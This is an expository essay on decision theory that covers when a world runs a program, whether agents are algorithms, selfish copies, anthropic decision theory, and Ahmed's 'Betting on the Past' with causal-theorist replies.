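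To find out whether the world runs a given program, you first suppose that its output is 0, by keeping only the distributions that give 1 no probability, and note what the physical world would then be like. You do the same for an output of 1 and compare. If the two physical worlds look the same, you have no grounds for saying that the program is running. If they have no history in common, the program is certainly running. In between, the amount of overlap determines how probable it is. In the simplest case, with one distribution on each side, we can write this as

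$$P(\text{the program runs}) = 1 - \sum_{\varphi \in \Phi} \min\big(P_0(\varphi),\, P_1(\varphi)\big)$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the computer is plugged in. Whether we assume the program outputs 0 or 1, the screen has a 70% chance of staying blank and a 30% chance of showing that output. The two probability distributions overlap by 70%, so the program runs with probability 30%.

Kosoy and Appel do this for all programs at once with an operation they call the bridge transform. It turns a belief about Φ × Γ into a belief about Φ × 2^Γ × Γ, where the middle term stands for everything the physical world leaves open about what programs output.

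An agent that knows its own source code can look for itself in a hypothesis that describes the world from outside. Its code takes a history of observations and returns an act. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether it will see a red room. It checks whether the world would look different if its program responded to a red room by raising the left hand rather than the right. If so, the hypothesis implies that the agent will see a red room.

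Both calculators pass the test, whatever their symbols mean, because each display would change if the sum were different. A predictor can pass without going through your reasoning step by step, as long as the box would be full for one answer and empty for the other. Γ covers short programs as well as long ones, so a world could run *d* in Carlsmith and in the squid-person while running the rest of Carlsmith's mind only once.

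The number of copies doesn't matter in this theory. Kosoy asks when two servers running the same AI stop being two copies. They might be in separate rooms, side by side, or combined into one machine that computes every byte twice in case a cosmic ray causes an error. A computer with thicker wires might even count as several. Since she sees no principled place to draw the line, she holds that a world either runs you on certain inputs or doesn't. On this view, the eleven computers that might have lowered Dr Evil's chance of being the duplicate are irrelevant. A world can still contain you twice in another sense, if it runs your program once with a red room as input and once with a green one.

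The test needs a hypothesis that already links programs to physics, and each program has only one real output, so nobody ever observes what would have followed from a different one. Kosoy's agent starts with a preference for simple hypotheses and learns from experience, for instance by running many programs and watching the screen. A hypothesis that ties the US economy to your choice of boxes is still possible, but it gets little weight if it is complicated. This may not satisfy MacAskill, who asked for an objective fact about the world, because the judgement depends on a hypothesis and on a measure of simplicity. Demski thinks this dependence is less worrying to anyone who already regards probabilities as subjective, though he agrees that extra room for disagreement is a drawback.

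### Genes, algorithms and payoffs

Even if someone settled when two systems run the same algorithm, it wouldn't follow that they are the same *agent*. In 2022 Sylvester Kollin argued that Yudkowsky and Soares build into FDT the assumption that systems running the same algorithm are the same agent, and then credit FDT with the results.

Kollin draws on a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant that decision theories differ in three independent ways. They can assess acts by their consequences or by the evidence they give, they can choose after taking in their observations or stick to the policy that looked best beforehand, and they can treat an agent as a physical thing or as an algorithm. These differences give eight possible theories. The four that assess consequences are:

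| | The agent is a physical thing | The agent is an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses after observing | CDT | TDT |
| Keeps to the best prior policy | updateless CDT | FDT |

The twins observe nothing that would change the best policy, so only the columns of the table matter for them, not the rows. Kollin concludes that FDT and CDT give the twins different advice solely because they differ on what an agent is. He adds that the theories are applied to different problems, since CDT counts two agents and FDT counts one. He compares them to two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which beings are conscious. The utilitarians will act differently, but we can't learn anything about ethics from that.

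To show that payoffs can't settle the matter, he invents *genetic decision theory*, on which an agent is a set of genes. On this theory, identical human twins are one agent, so if they face a prisoner's dilemma, the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect, and the theory recommends cooperating. By its own calculation of payoffs, it "outperforms" CDT in the same way FDT does, but nobody would take this as evidence that a person is their genes.

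A commenter objected that the genetic view is factually wrong because identical twins often choose differently, and predictably so. A second commenter described a game against someone with your genes but a different decision theory. Under the two-button payoffs, the follower of genetic decision theory expects $1,000,000 and gets nothing, while a twin who follows CDT gets $1,001,000.

Kollin agreed that the genetic view is bad and said this was his point. It fails because it makes false predictions, which we can discover without comparing anyone's winnings. If treating agents as algorithms is better, he argued, it must be because it describes the world more accurately. He thought this might well be true for exact copies. But he doubted that treating merely similar agents as algorithms would secure cooperation between them, because slightly different programs may not share any output in the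 sense FDT requires. He thought such cooperation would require EDT's way of assessing acts.

Predictive accuracy can rule out the genetic view, but it is less helpful in choosing between the other two. Suppose identical human twins press the same button 60% of the time, whichever button one of them presses. Someone who knew this would expect $600,000 from sending and $401,000 from taking, and could still think of the other twin as a separate person. The genetic theorist wrongly predicted that the twins *always* match. That prediction is true of exact software twins, but an EDT agent who thinks there are two agents can make it just as well as a follower of Soares who thinks there is one. Even a causal agent can predict the match perfectly while denying that it is a reason to send. So we can use accuracy to judge how closely the twins' choices match, but not whether the choices belong to one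 agent.

### Seeing oneself as an algorithm

Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer on decision theory, used Kollin's distinction in a later online discussion to explain why he doubts that he should think of himself as an algorithm. He doesn't find the verdicts in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples nearly as obvious as they do, because the problems are so unlike anything people have experienced. The person he was arguing with found the same intuitions very convincing, so they could make little progress by comparing cases.

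DiGiovanni also dislikes what the idea can imply. If you see yourself as an algorithm that runs in many possible worlds, you may want a policy that ignores some of what you know, even about mathematics. In his example, someone asks you for $100 because the first digit of pi is odd, and says they would have given you $10,000 if it had been even, provided they predicted that you would pay. To an agent that hasn't yet considered pi and thinks odd and even equally likely, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. But the digit is 3, and there is no possible world in which it is even. He finds it bizarre to pay on behalf of a version of yourself who lives in an impossible world.

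DiGiovanni's third doubt is that algorithms are abstractions people use to describe physical processes with inputs and outputs, not basic things in the world. This counts against Nesov's suggestion that the agent *is* the algorithm, but not against the pattern reading, which identifies you with the physical instances. Someone in the discussion asked why a person couldn't see themselves as several physical objects, and the third doubt doesn't rule that out. DiGiovanni resists it for a separate reason, which is that he denies that two things with exactly the same physical structure must be the same person.

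Even Soares doesn't claim that the two agents in the squid-person case are one. The dispute is only about whether to choose as if a shared abstraction determined both agents' acts. One can choose this way without believing that algorithms are basic, just as a shopkeeper can rely on arithmetic without a view on whether numbers exist. But one needs some way to tell which distant acts the abstraction determines.

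## Copies whose interests conflict

Carlsmith's selfish twins each wanted money for a different bank account, but a single shared choice could make them both rich. Wei Dai describes two copies who can't both do well. Somebody is going to copy you once and then label the two copies A and B at random. A gets a button and will be tortured if A presses it, but if A doesn't, B will be tortured for longer.

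### Before and after the label

Wei Dai gives no durations, so suppose that pressing costs A one hour of torture and not pressing costs B two.

Before the copying, you want A to press. Yudkowsky considers a similar split in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, where one of your future selves will see red and the other green, and it seems you should expect each colour with a probability of 50%. If you likewise expect to wake as A or B at even odds, your expected torture is half an hour if A presses and an hour if A doesn't. Someone in the discussion of Wei Dai's case rejected such odds. He was certain that he would be the original and equally certain that he would be the copy, because both would remember expecting it. On that view, you face one hour of torture if A presses and two if A doesn't, so pressing is still better.

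Once A has read the label, a selfish A compares one hour of torture with none and leaves the button alone.

The copies could also choose after they exist but before they see their labels. Suppose each must leave an instruction that will bind it if it turns out to be A. A selfish causal agent who takes itself to be one of the two won't leave an instruction to press. It would lose an hour if it is A and gain nothing if it is B, since what happens to B depends on the other copy's instruction. On the pattern reading, both instructions are yours, so you leave the instruction to press.

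| When you decide | CDT, "you" are one instance | CDT, "you" are every instance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | press | press |
| After the copying, before the labels | don't press | press |
| As A, after reading the label | don't press | don't press |

The pattern reading makes a difference only at the middle stage. Once the labels appear, "you", when said to A, no longer includes B. B also has no button, so B makes no choice that A's could match.

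Wei Dai thinks that a human copy would probably refuse to press the button, whatever anyone argued. An ideally rational copy would press it, he thinks, because refusing violates consistency over time. Before the copying, you would pay for a device that presses the button automatically, but afterwards A would pay to have it removed. Someone who sold you both services would collect two fees and leave everything as it was. Wei Dai concludes that A must mind the torture of any copy as much as A's own.

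But A may want something different from what you wanted. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares selfish copies with two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They accept the same sentence but could end up at war. Similarly, "spare me pain" covered both future copies when you thought it before the copying, but it covers only A when A thinks it. Armstrong holds that agents can commit their future selves to a decision unless those selves have different preferences, as he thinks selfish copies do. So you have a good reason to restrict A's choices in advance, but it's harder to see why A should cooperate.

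### What "only for myself" could mean

There are several ways to build a selfish program, and copying separates them.

An agent's goal could specify a particular machine by description, such as "money for the machine with serial number 4071". A copy would inherit this goal, so both would want the original to be rich. Their goals wouldn't conflict, but the copy wouldn't be selfish in the ordinary sense.

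The goal could instead be "money for this machine". The copies' desires then have the same wording but different beneficiaries, just as the two park signs applied to different lawns. This is indexical selfishness, which is also why the simulation in Newcomb's problem did not care whether the real chooser got the million.

Or the program could revise its description of itself as it learns more. Before it learns its label, the description might be "whoever has these memories", which fits both copies. Once copy A learns its label, the description becomes "whoever has these memories and is A". Until it found out that it was A, such a program would want A to press. Human selfishness may be closest to this, since people normally identify their future selves by memory and have never needed to choose between two of them. One commenter argued that because human minds express so many of their wants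 as hopes and fears about "my" future experience, copying a mind virtually guarantees this kind of inconsistency.

Another commenter imagined a robot built to maximise a number, H, stored in its own memory. Copying the robot creates a second such number. If "H" means the number in the robot now deciding, A refuses to press. The commenter thought that if "H" meant the sum or average over all descendants of the deciding state, the robot would press no matter when it decided. But B isn't descended from A, so if A counts from its own present state, it counts only itself and refuses. To make A press, the designer would have to make it count from the robot that existed before the copying.

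While two selfish copies are still identical, neither can take advantage of the other. Suppose each twin has a button that moves $100 from the other's account to its own for a fee of $1. A causal agent on the instance reading expects to gain $99 by pressing, whatever the twin does. Both therefore press, the transfers cancel out, and each loses $1. On the pattern reading, the button only moves your money between your own accounts, so you have no reason to pay the fee.

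Under the pattern reading, selfishness therefore seems to become concern for both copies. But most payoffs arrive after the copies have seen different things and become different people. If you are about to become two people with different payoffs, you need a way to combine those payoffs into a single value before you can choose.

### Adding and averaging

You could add up the copies' fortunes or average them. As with Dr Evil, the choice makes no difference if the number of copies is fixed.

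Whether you add or average the copies' welfare can matter when your choice affects how many copies there are. Suppose you can remain one person and receive $3,000, or become two people who receive $2,000 each. Assume that money measures how well each life goes. Splitting raises the total from $3,000 to $4,000 but lowers the average from $3,000 to $2,000. So you should split if you add and remain one person if you average.

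Both methods have unattractive consequences. If you add the copies' payoffs, you should prefer becoming a thousand people with $4 each to remaining one person with $3,000. If you average them, and two copies have $3,000 and $1,000, you should approve of painlessly removing the poorer copy because the average would rise from $2,000 to $3,000, even though that copy might object.

The pattern reading doesn't settle the choice between them, because it implies that you are in two places but leaves open whether that makes you better off.

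### A coupon that pays on tails

Armstrong replaces credences about who one is with the choice between adding and averaging. In his anthropic decision theory (ADT), an agent needs only the probability an outsider would give each possible world, its own preferences, and the knowledge that identical agents decide alike.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and creates one agent if it lands heads, or two identical agents in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each agent can buy a coupon for £*x* that pays £1 on tails. If they all buy, the expected gains are

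$$\text{total:}\quad \tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x \qquad\qquad \text{average:}\quad \tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x$$

Agents who care about the total should buy for less than £2/3, and agents who care about the average should buy for less than £1/2. At 60p, buying gains 10p by the first measure and loses 10p by the second.

A causal thirder would also pay up to £2/3 for this coupon, and a causal halfer up to £1/2. But Armstrong's agents all give tails a probability of one half and differ only in what they want.

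Armstrong's main argument for these prices is that an agent who knew in advance that the experimenters might copy her would commit her copies to buying at the right price for her goals. If there was no such earlier agent, he appeals to the principle that a problem's history doesn't matter when the choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.

Selfish agents are harder, partly because Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. Call the two possible agents Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that after heads each is equally likely to be the one who exists. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty after tails, but after heads she cares about whichever of the two exists. The table gives the value of buying in each case.

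| What the agent cares about | Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 2/3 |
| The average | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |
| Herself, physically | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | 2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |

So two agents who both want money "only for myself" can disagree about a 60p coupon. The psychological version is odd, though, because Beauty stops caring about Snow White after tails, even though Snow White has exactly the same psychology as Beauty, just as she would have had after heads. If psychology were what mattered, Beauty should care about both. Armstrong takes the confusion as evidence that selfishness isn't a stable concept. He thinks we should work out a useful notion of identity from an agent's preferences, not the other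 way round.

The gap in price can be enormous. Armstrong considers a philosopher who bets on whether the universe is small or large. Physics makes the two equally likely, but the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who cares about the total accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one that the universe is large, because winning there would enrich a trillion trillion people. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher bets at even odds. By the logic of the table, however, even odds are right only for a psychologically selfish philosopher. A physically selfish one who probably wouldn't exist in the small universe has almost nothing to lose there, and would accept the long odds too.

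ADT also covers agents who aren't identical. Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if it is true whenever both believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, because two players who believe it will both cooperate. "We will choose differently" isn't, because two players who believe it will each expect to gain by defecting, so both will defect, making the belief false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility given that linking.

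Suppose each agent in the coupon case cares about a common cause, but has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value the coupon at 5p more. At a price of 60p, if both believe they will choose alike, both buy whether or not they like the colour. At 69p, an agent with that belief would buy only if they liked the colour, so the belief could turn out false.

Armstrong claims only that agents can gain by following ADT, not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice. When agents want different things, ADT needs an agreed way to divide the gains, so it can't help with the torture button, where a selfish A has nothing to gain from any agreement and B makes no decision that could be linked to A's.

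### A hundred copies of the world

If copies share every experience until the end of the universe, it's less clear that two are worth more than one. Wei Dai raises this in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. "Independent" means that the copies, like Carlsmith's twins, match without physically influencing one another.

In his story, the predictor Omega tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation, and that a hundred identical copies of it are running in different parts of the real universe. The organisation that maintains them is running out of money. It can either shut down 99 copies and keep one running permanently, or take a fair gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred running and a 99% chance of losing them all. The organisation is indifferent, so Omega lets you choose.

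Wei Dai would keep the one copy, and guesses that most people would too. Suppose each simulation is worth 1 if it continues and 0 if it doesn't. The expected total is 1 for both options (the gamble gives 0.01 × 100), which is why the organisation has no preference. If you instead average over the simulations that survive, and count 0 if none do, keeping one copy is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.01.

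One commenter explained the preference as ordinary caution about risk. Another pointed out that people are cautious with money because their first $100 helps them more than their last. Applying this to copies would require explaining why the first copy is worth more than the hundredth, which was Wei Dai's question.

A third asked what would happen if somebody else were running fifty more copies whose future was secure. He thought indifference would then look more reasonable. Both methods give indifference in this case, because the expected total is 51 either way and the average is always 1. This suggests that Wei Dai's preference is mainly for the survival of *at least one* copy. If so, the preference is fragile, because a large enough universe may already contain other copies.

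Averaging also implies that torturing two identical people is no worse than torturing one. Conclusions of this kind led Bostrom to insist that there are two separate pains. It's hard to hold both that a second identical life adds almost nothing and that a second identical pain adds as much as the first. Wei Dai offers no solution and admits that the intuition seems to conflict with some of his own ideas. He can still say that A should spare B, because A and B are no longer identical once they have read their labels.

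A person who cares only about the particular simulation they are in, and not about the 99 other copies, has a 1% chance of surviving under either option.

### Killed and replaced

A commenter on Soares's notes agrees that two identical copies are both "you" when it comes to decisions. But he would consider it a loss if someone killed him and instantly put an exact copy in his place, because his own stream of consciousness would have ended.

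Another commenter asked how he could know that this doesn't happen all the time. If an exact duplicate replaced the whole universe many times a second, everybody's experience would be the same, just as characters in a film can't notice the gaps between frames. On this view, memory alone creates the impression of a continuous self, and the replacement would have the same memories.

The first commenter answered that he would find such a universe very sad. If someone tortured the people in half of all future quantum branches, he said, the people in the other half would notice nothing, but we would still object.

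His answer shows that we can care about losses we would never detect. A woman may want her husband to be faithful even if she would never find out otherwise. But his opponent also explained where the fear comes from. We picture something in the brain that will be left in darkness when the copy walks away, and no such thing exists. If the fear depends on this picture, it should fade once we reject it. If it doesn't fade, we may just value this particular body's survival, and a third participant argued that no physical fact makes that a mistake.

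### Choosing for all, caring about one

This commenter accepts the pattern reading for choosing but rejects it for caring. This is consistent, because how many bodies move when I decide doesn't determine whose pain I mind. An FDT agent does the same when she chooses for herself and her twin but wants money only for her own account. Someone on the same forum recommended a milder version for people who suspect they have copies in simulations. On this version, they would think of themselves as all the copies and decide for all of them, but could give most weight to what the copy outside the simulations achieves.

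The combination has a cost when the copies stand to gain different amounts. Return to the machines in Oslo and Lima, but let each keep its own money. A machine earns $10 by printing 1, and the Oslo machine also pays the $12 fee. Both must print the same thing, so printing 1 costs Oslo $2 and earns Lima $10. If neither machine knows where it is and each wants money only for itself, printing 1 is worth

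$$-2q + 10(1-q) = 10 - 12q$$

where *q* is the probability of being in Oslo. The machines should print 1 only if *q* is below 5/6. One could treat *q* as a share of concern instead of a probability, but a selfish machine can't choose without some value for it. It has stopped asking which instance is making the choice, and still has to ask which instance will be paid.

Someone who also applies the pattern reading to what they care about doesn't need *q*, because both payoffs are theirs and total $8. But they must then regard a copy's survival as their own and, whenever the number of copies can change, decide whether to add or average the copies' payoffs.

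## A bet on the past with no copies

The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a chooser who has no copies and knows exactly who and where she is. Unlike the selfish machines in Oslo and Lima, she has no doubt about who will be paid. His case, now usually called "Betting on the Past", appears in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a preprint of a paper he published in 2014.

Billie has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it. He tells Suzie to choose between two bets.

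| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | +$1 | −$10 |

Billie then reveals that P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now. Suzie is a determinist, so she thinks earlier events and the laws of nature settle whatever she does. Like Carlsmith, she is also a compatibilist and thinks her choice is still free.

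If Suzie takes Bet 2, the past was such as to make her take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Under EDT she compares these two results and takes Bet 2. Under CDT she holds her credence in P fixed, because nothing she does now affects yesterday. If that credence is *c*, then

$$E(\text{Bet 1}) = 10c - (1-c) = 11c - 1 \qquad\qquad E(\text{Bet 2}) = c - 10(1-c) = 11c - 10$$

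Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *c* is, so a causal agent takes the bet that she is certain to lose. A bookie could offer it to her repeatedly and collect $1 each time.

Ahmed's more careful version replaces yesterday with Christmas Day, 10 million BC. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on that day, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

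Nothing was running Suzie's algorithm in 10 million BC. "You" therefore refers to the same single body on both the pattern reading and the instance reading, and there is nobody else she might turn out to be. In the twin case, a causal agent could gain $999,000 by letting "you" refer to both programs, but here CDT favours Bet 1 by $9 on every reading.

### A bet against the laws of nature

The calculation depends on what would have been true if Suzie had acted otherwise, which Ahmed works out using Lewis's account. To find out what would have happened if she had raised her hand, we look at the possible worlds most like ours in which she raises it. According to Lewis, these worlds share our entire past until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs. For example, one neuron fires that didn't fire in our world, and her hand goes up. This breaks our laws of nature, but only slightly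 and once. The ancient past is the same whether or not she raises her hand, so the truth value of P is the same too.

If Suzie will in fact lower her hand, then P is true, and she could win $10 with Bet 1 only in a world where the laws of nature have failed. Ahmed concludes that Bet 1 amounts to a bet at 10 to 1 that the laws are about to break, and Suzie is sure that they aren't.

One reply redefines causation. On the "agency theory", A causes B if B remains correlated with A even when somebody freely manipulates A. What Suzie does with her hand would then causally influence what happened in 10 million BC, and CDT would recommend Bet 2. But every other human act would also influence all the past events that determined it. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this result is still about causation, though he says that anyone who disagrees can conclude that we constantly affect the distant past.

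Ahmed thinks his case is more damaging to CDT than Newcomb's problem is. Many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor never erred, but everyone he has asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2. Sensible people are also much more likely to believe in determinism than in an infallible predictor.

But it isn't clear what the people in the pubs were agreeing to. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post about a chapter of Ahmed's book on the subject, Schwarz objects to how the bet is worded and settled. If Billie decides who has won by looking at Suzie's hand, the payoff depends on the hand's position, which Suzie causes, so even under CDT she should lower it. P as first stated is also partly about what she does, and she can make it false by taking Bet 1.

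The word "actual" in "actual laws" is ambiguous in a subtler way. Schwarz illustrates this with a bet that everything is just as it actually is. Read naturally, this bet can't lose. But suppose you take it and ask what would have happened if you had bet the other way. Things would have differed from how they actually are, at least in which bet you took, so the other bet would have won. CDT seems to advise betting against a truism, but only because "actually" changes meaning partway through the reasoning. Schwarz argues that P can lead to the same mistake.

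To avoid all this, P should only list possible arrangements of matter in the distant past. In Schwarz's own version, the chooser badly wants such a proposition to be true and also enjoys raising her hand. Schwarz would raise his hand in her place, though without much confidence. The case looks to him like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world in the role of the prediction.

### Control without change

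Carlsmith cites Ahmed's bet as a simpler version of something he noticed about the twins. Suppose the authorities copy you on Monday and you choose a button on Friday. Running your Monday state forward through the program with Friday's inputs leads to only one button. If you send the million on Friday, it was already true on Monday that your state would lead to sending. To check, you could run a Monday copy that nobody has touched since and watch it press the button you pressed.

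Carlsmith doesn't think this changes the past. Replacing the milk in your fridge with juice changes what is in the fridge, but your Monday state was never one thing and then another. He distinguishes this kind of change from *controlling* something, which means deciding what will always have been true. He suggests that in a deterministic world you can change the past about as much as the future, which is "not at all, and enough to matter for practical purposes."

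Yudkowsky makes the same distinction about the future in his blog post *Timeless Control*. A lamp is off at 7:00, you flip a switch, and at 7:02 it is on. The lamp has changed, but its state at 7:02 has not, because it was never off at 7:02. For a single moment to change, it would need a second kind of time to change in, and moments of that second time would need a third. So if control required changing a moment, nobody would ever have had any control. You control a moment by determining what it contains.

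Yudkowsky argues that determinism doesn't rule out control, because nobody could calculate the outcome from the state of the world at dawn without also calculating something just like your deciding. Determinism seems to rule out control because we picture your choice and the outcome as fixed separately at dawn, which would mean your choice made no difference. Physics may determine that a glass of water will spill, and it can still be true that the water wouldn't have spilled if you hadn't dropped the glass.

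This shows that determination and control are compatible, but it doesn't show that Suzie has any control over 10 million BC. Yudkowsky's causal arrows run from earlier to later, so when he imagines changing something at 7:00, the effects appear at 7:30. Carlsmith extends the argument to the past, asking why a fixed past should stop you from deciding it if a fixed future doesn't. A causal theorist can answer, as with the twins' whiteboards, that your decision causally affects the future but not the past.

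*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* suggests a more cautious version of Carlsmith's claim, that when we say the past would have been different, we mean only that a version of you who chose differently belongs in an imagined world with a different past. Ahmed's picture is similar. He thinks we should see a decision as a choice between roads that were always separate, rather than as a fork in one road. Usually the roads' pasts differ only in microscopic ways that nobody cares about, but Suzie cares because she has bet money on them.

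### Before the earliest instance

Soares's rule, that you control nothing before your earliest instance, seems to imply that Suzie cannot control P. If P is fixed, Bet 1 is better by $9, and she is sure to lose money on the pattern reading.

Yet *notes on can you control the past*, where Soares states the rule, also contains an argument for Bet 2. He says that a causal agent gets the twins case wrong because it counts outcomes that can't happen. If the laws hold, "Suzie raises her hand and P is true" can't happen either. Without the impossible outcomes, she is choosing between losing $1 and winning $1.

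Another example in the notes shows why Soares might still hesitate. Someone offers you a choice between a cookie and a bonk on the head, and says your choice will match how a heavily biased coin has already landed. Soares finds it weird to imagine your choice controlling the coin, because the coin isn't about you or your algorithm. The world of 10 million BC wasn't about Suzie either, but unlike the coin, it led to her through the events in between.

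A commenter on an online post about Ahmed's bet found a way to keep the rule and still win the dollar. A program can't influence its own code, but it does influence what the code computes. Similarly, Suzie can't influence the ancient state of the world, but she can influence what that state leads to, which is what P is about. The rule allows this because her hand moves long after her earliest instance.

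The suggestion works for P as Ahmed words it, but not if P is just a list of particle arrangements that doesn't mention Suzie. As long as the laws hold, the list can cover exactly the arrangements that lead to a lowered hand, so bets on the two versions of P would pay the same. It would be strange if she could control one version and not the other.

Soares's rule gives another strange result if somebody forecasts Suzie's choice. The post describes a perfect forecaster who wrote a note a hundred years ago, and the bet now depends on that note. If the forecaster worked through Suzie's reasoning, that was an earlier instance of it, as in Newcomb's problem. By Soares's rule, she can then affect the note but not the ancient particles, although anyone who knew the laws could work out the note from the particles.

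People disagree in a similar way about what FDT recommends. The post's writer first argued that an agent following logical decision theory (the family that includes FDT and UDT) would take Bet 2 if P were about yesterday, when the agent's algorithm already existed, but would lose its influence as the date moved back towards the birth of the universe. He gave this up when the commenter replied that the date was irrelevant. Another commenter said that a UDT agent takes Bet 2. DiGiovanni has listed Ahmed's bet among his doubts about these theories, because some interpretations of them give an answer that seems wrong.

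The definition of FDT leaves room for both views. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which presents the theory, bases it on "subjunctive dependence", in which several implementations of one mathematical function give the same result for logical reasons. Suzie's function has only one implementation, so on a strict reading no arrow runs from it to 10 million BC, and FDT gives the same advice as CDT. But one could also say that "the ancient state leads to a lowered hand" is itself a mathematical fact that includes the output of Suzie's function and so varies with it. FDT's formula doesn't settle which diagram is right.

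### Fixing the past or fixing the laws

If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail what Suzie does, so nobody can hold both fixed and imagine her doing something else. Lewis held the past fixed and let the laws differ. In 2016 the philosopher Cian Dorr argued for holding the laws fixed instead. On his account, if you had blinked once more while reading this sentence, the past would have been slightly different all the way back. P would likewise have been false if Suzie had raised her hand, so if CDT uses Dorr's account, she should lower it.

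Ahmed objects that a theory like this no longer deserves to be called causal. Schwarz doesn't think the name matters much, since one can favour CDT for its advice in Newcomb's problem rather than for a view about causation. But he shares some of the worry. On Dorr's account, P would be true if Suzie lowered her hand, but not *because* she lowered it. Nothing good would happen as a result of her act, so it's hard to see what would make the act good.

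Keeping the past and giving up the laws has a worse consequence, which Schwarz considers the real challenge to CDT. Suppose you are 95% confident of a deterministic theory of physics. You affirm the theory by raising your hand or deny it by lowering your hand, and you want to say something true. Let P now say that this theory and the ancient state of the world together entail that you lower your hand. The table gives your chance of saying something true. (The 95% is an illustration, but the reasoning is Schwarz's.)

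| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your hand and affirm the theory** | 0% | 95% |
| **Lower your hand and deny it** | 5% | 100% |

If P is true and you raise your hand, the theory is false and you have affirmed a falsehood. If P is false and you lower your hand, the theory is also false and you have rightly denied it. Denying the theory is better in both columns, so under CDT you should deny it even though you are 95% sure it is true. Elga discusses a very similar case in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*.

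Dorr's account gives the sensible answer here, but it fails when the evidence is about the past. In his earlier post *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz supposes that God has told you that P is true. You can raise your hand to deny P or lower it to affirm P. If you lower it, you speak truly. But on Dorr's account, P would have been false if you had raised your hand, so you would have spoken truly then too. Denying P never does worse in a deterministic world, and it does better in those where P is false whatever you do. So on Dorr's account, CDT recommends denying P even though God has told you it is true.

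EDT, like CDT, can give odd advice under determinism. Suppose you have strong evidence for both the theory and P, and you can accept or reject the two together. If you lower your hand, you accept them and are very probably right. If you raise it, you reject them and are certainly right, because nobody can raise a hand if both are true. An EDT agent therefore raises her hand, rejecting what all her evidence supports. This seems less serious than Suzie's lost dollar, since the agent who raises her hand says something true.

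Other philosophers have tried to keep both the laws and the past. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, argues that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the early universe would have been the same. Schwarz explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* why he isn't convinced. Williamson and Sandgren offer two repairs in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One of them adds impossible worlds to the theory, so that Suzie can consider raising her hand with both the past and the laws in place. But Schwarz had already asked how anyone could assign a value to an outcome that contradicts itself. Defenders of FDT face the same question when they imagine a program returning an output it doesn't return.

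Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by emphasising that laws work as predictors. This is close to Schwarz's idea that Ahmed's bet is a version of Newcomb's problem. If it is, a committed two-boxer can take Bet 1, lose the dollar and say, as two-boxers usually do, that she made the best of a situation she couldn't affect.

### Where CDT applies

A causal theorist could also say that CDT doesn't determine what Suzie should do. Schwarz leans towards this view. He suspects there is no fact about what you should do in these cases, because supposing that you act differently has no definite meaning when the options are tied so closely to the laws and the past. Some versions of CDT already give no verdict in these cases.

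*Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), by the philosopher Boris Kment, argues that how far you should follow EDT or CDT depends on how strongly you believe that facts you can't affect determine your act. Suzie is sure that such facts determine hers, so she follows EDT and takes Bet 2. Someone facing Newcomb's problem may have no such belief, and in that case can take both boxes.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader proposed a different boundary: CDT works as long as other agents can't predict the chooser. He compared it to Newtonian physics, which we don't call wrong just because it fails at very high speeds. The twins fall outside this domain because each can predict the other perfectly, given its own act. He believed that most ordinary situations fall inside it, and that whether a given case does is an empirical question. Carlsmith replied that he would still call CDT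 wrong, because he wants a theory that gets every case right, but that the choice of word doesn't matter much.

Suzie's case is awkward for this proposal because it doesn't require anyone to predict her, or even be able to. If CDT applies whenever other agents can't predict the act, then it applies to Suzie, and following it still loses her the dollar. If CDT applies only to acts that are unpredictable *in principle*, then in a deterministic world it never applies to anyone. Ahmed objects to this kind of retreat because it would turn evidence for determinism into evidence that CDT isn't about creatures like us.

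He also shows that giving up determinism wouldn't be enough. Let Q be another proposition about the ancient past, linked to Suzie's choice only probabilistically. Q has a 20% probability if she takes the first bet and an 80% probability if she takes the second.

| | Q is true | Q is false | What she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First bet** | +$3 | −$1 | −$0.20 |
| **Second bet** | +$1 | −$3 | +$0.20 |

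Under CDT, the first bet is better by $2, whichever column she is in. She no longer loses every time, but she loses 20 cents on average when she could have gained 20 cents.

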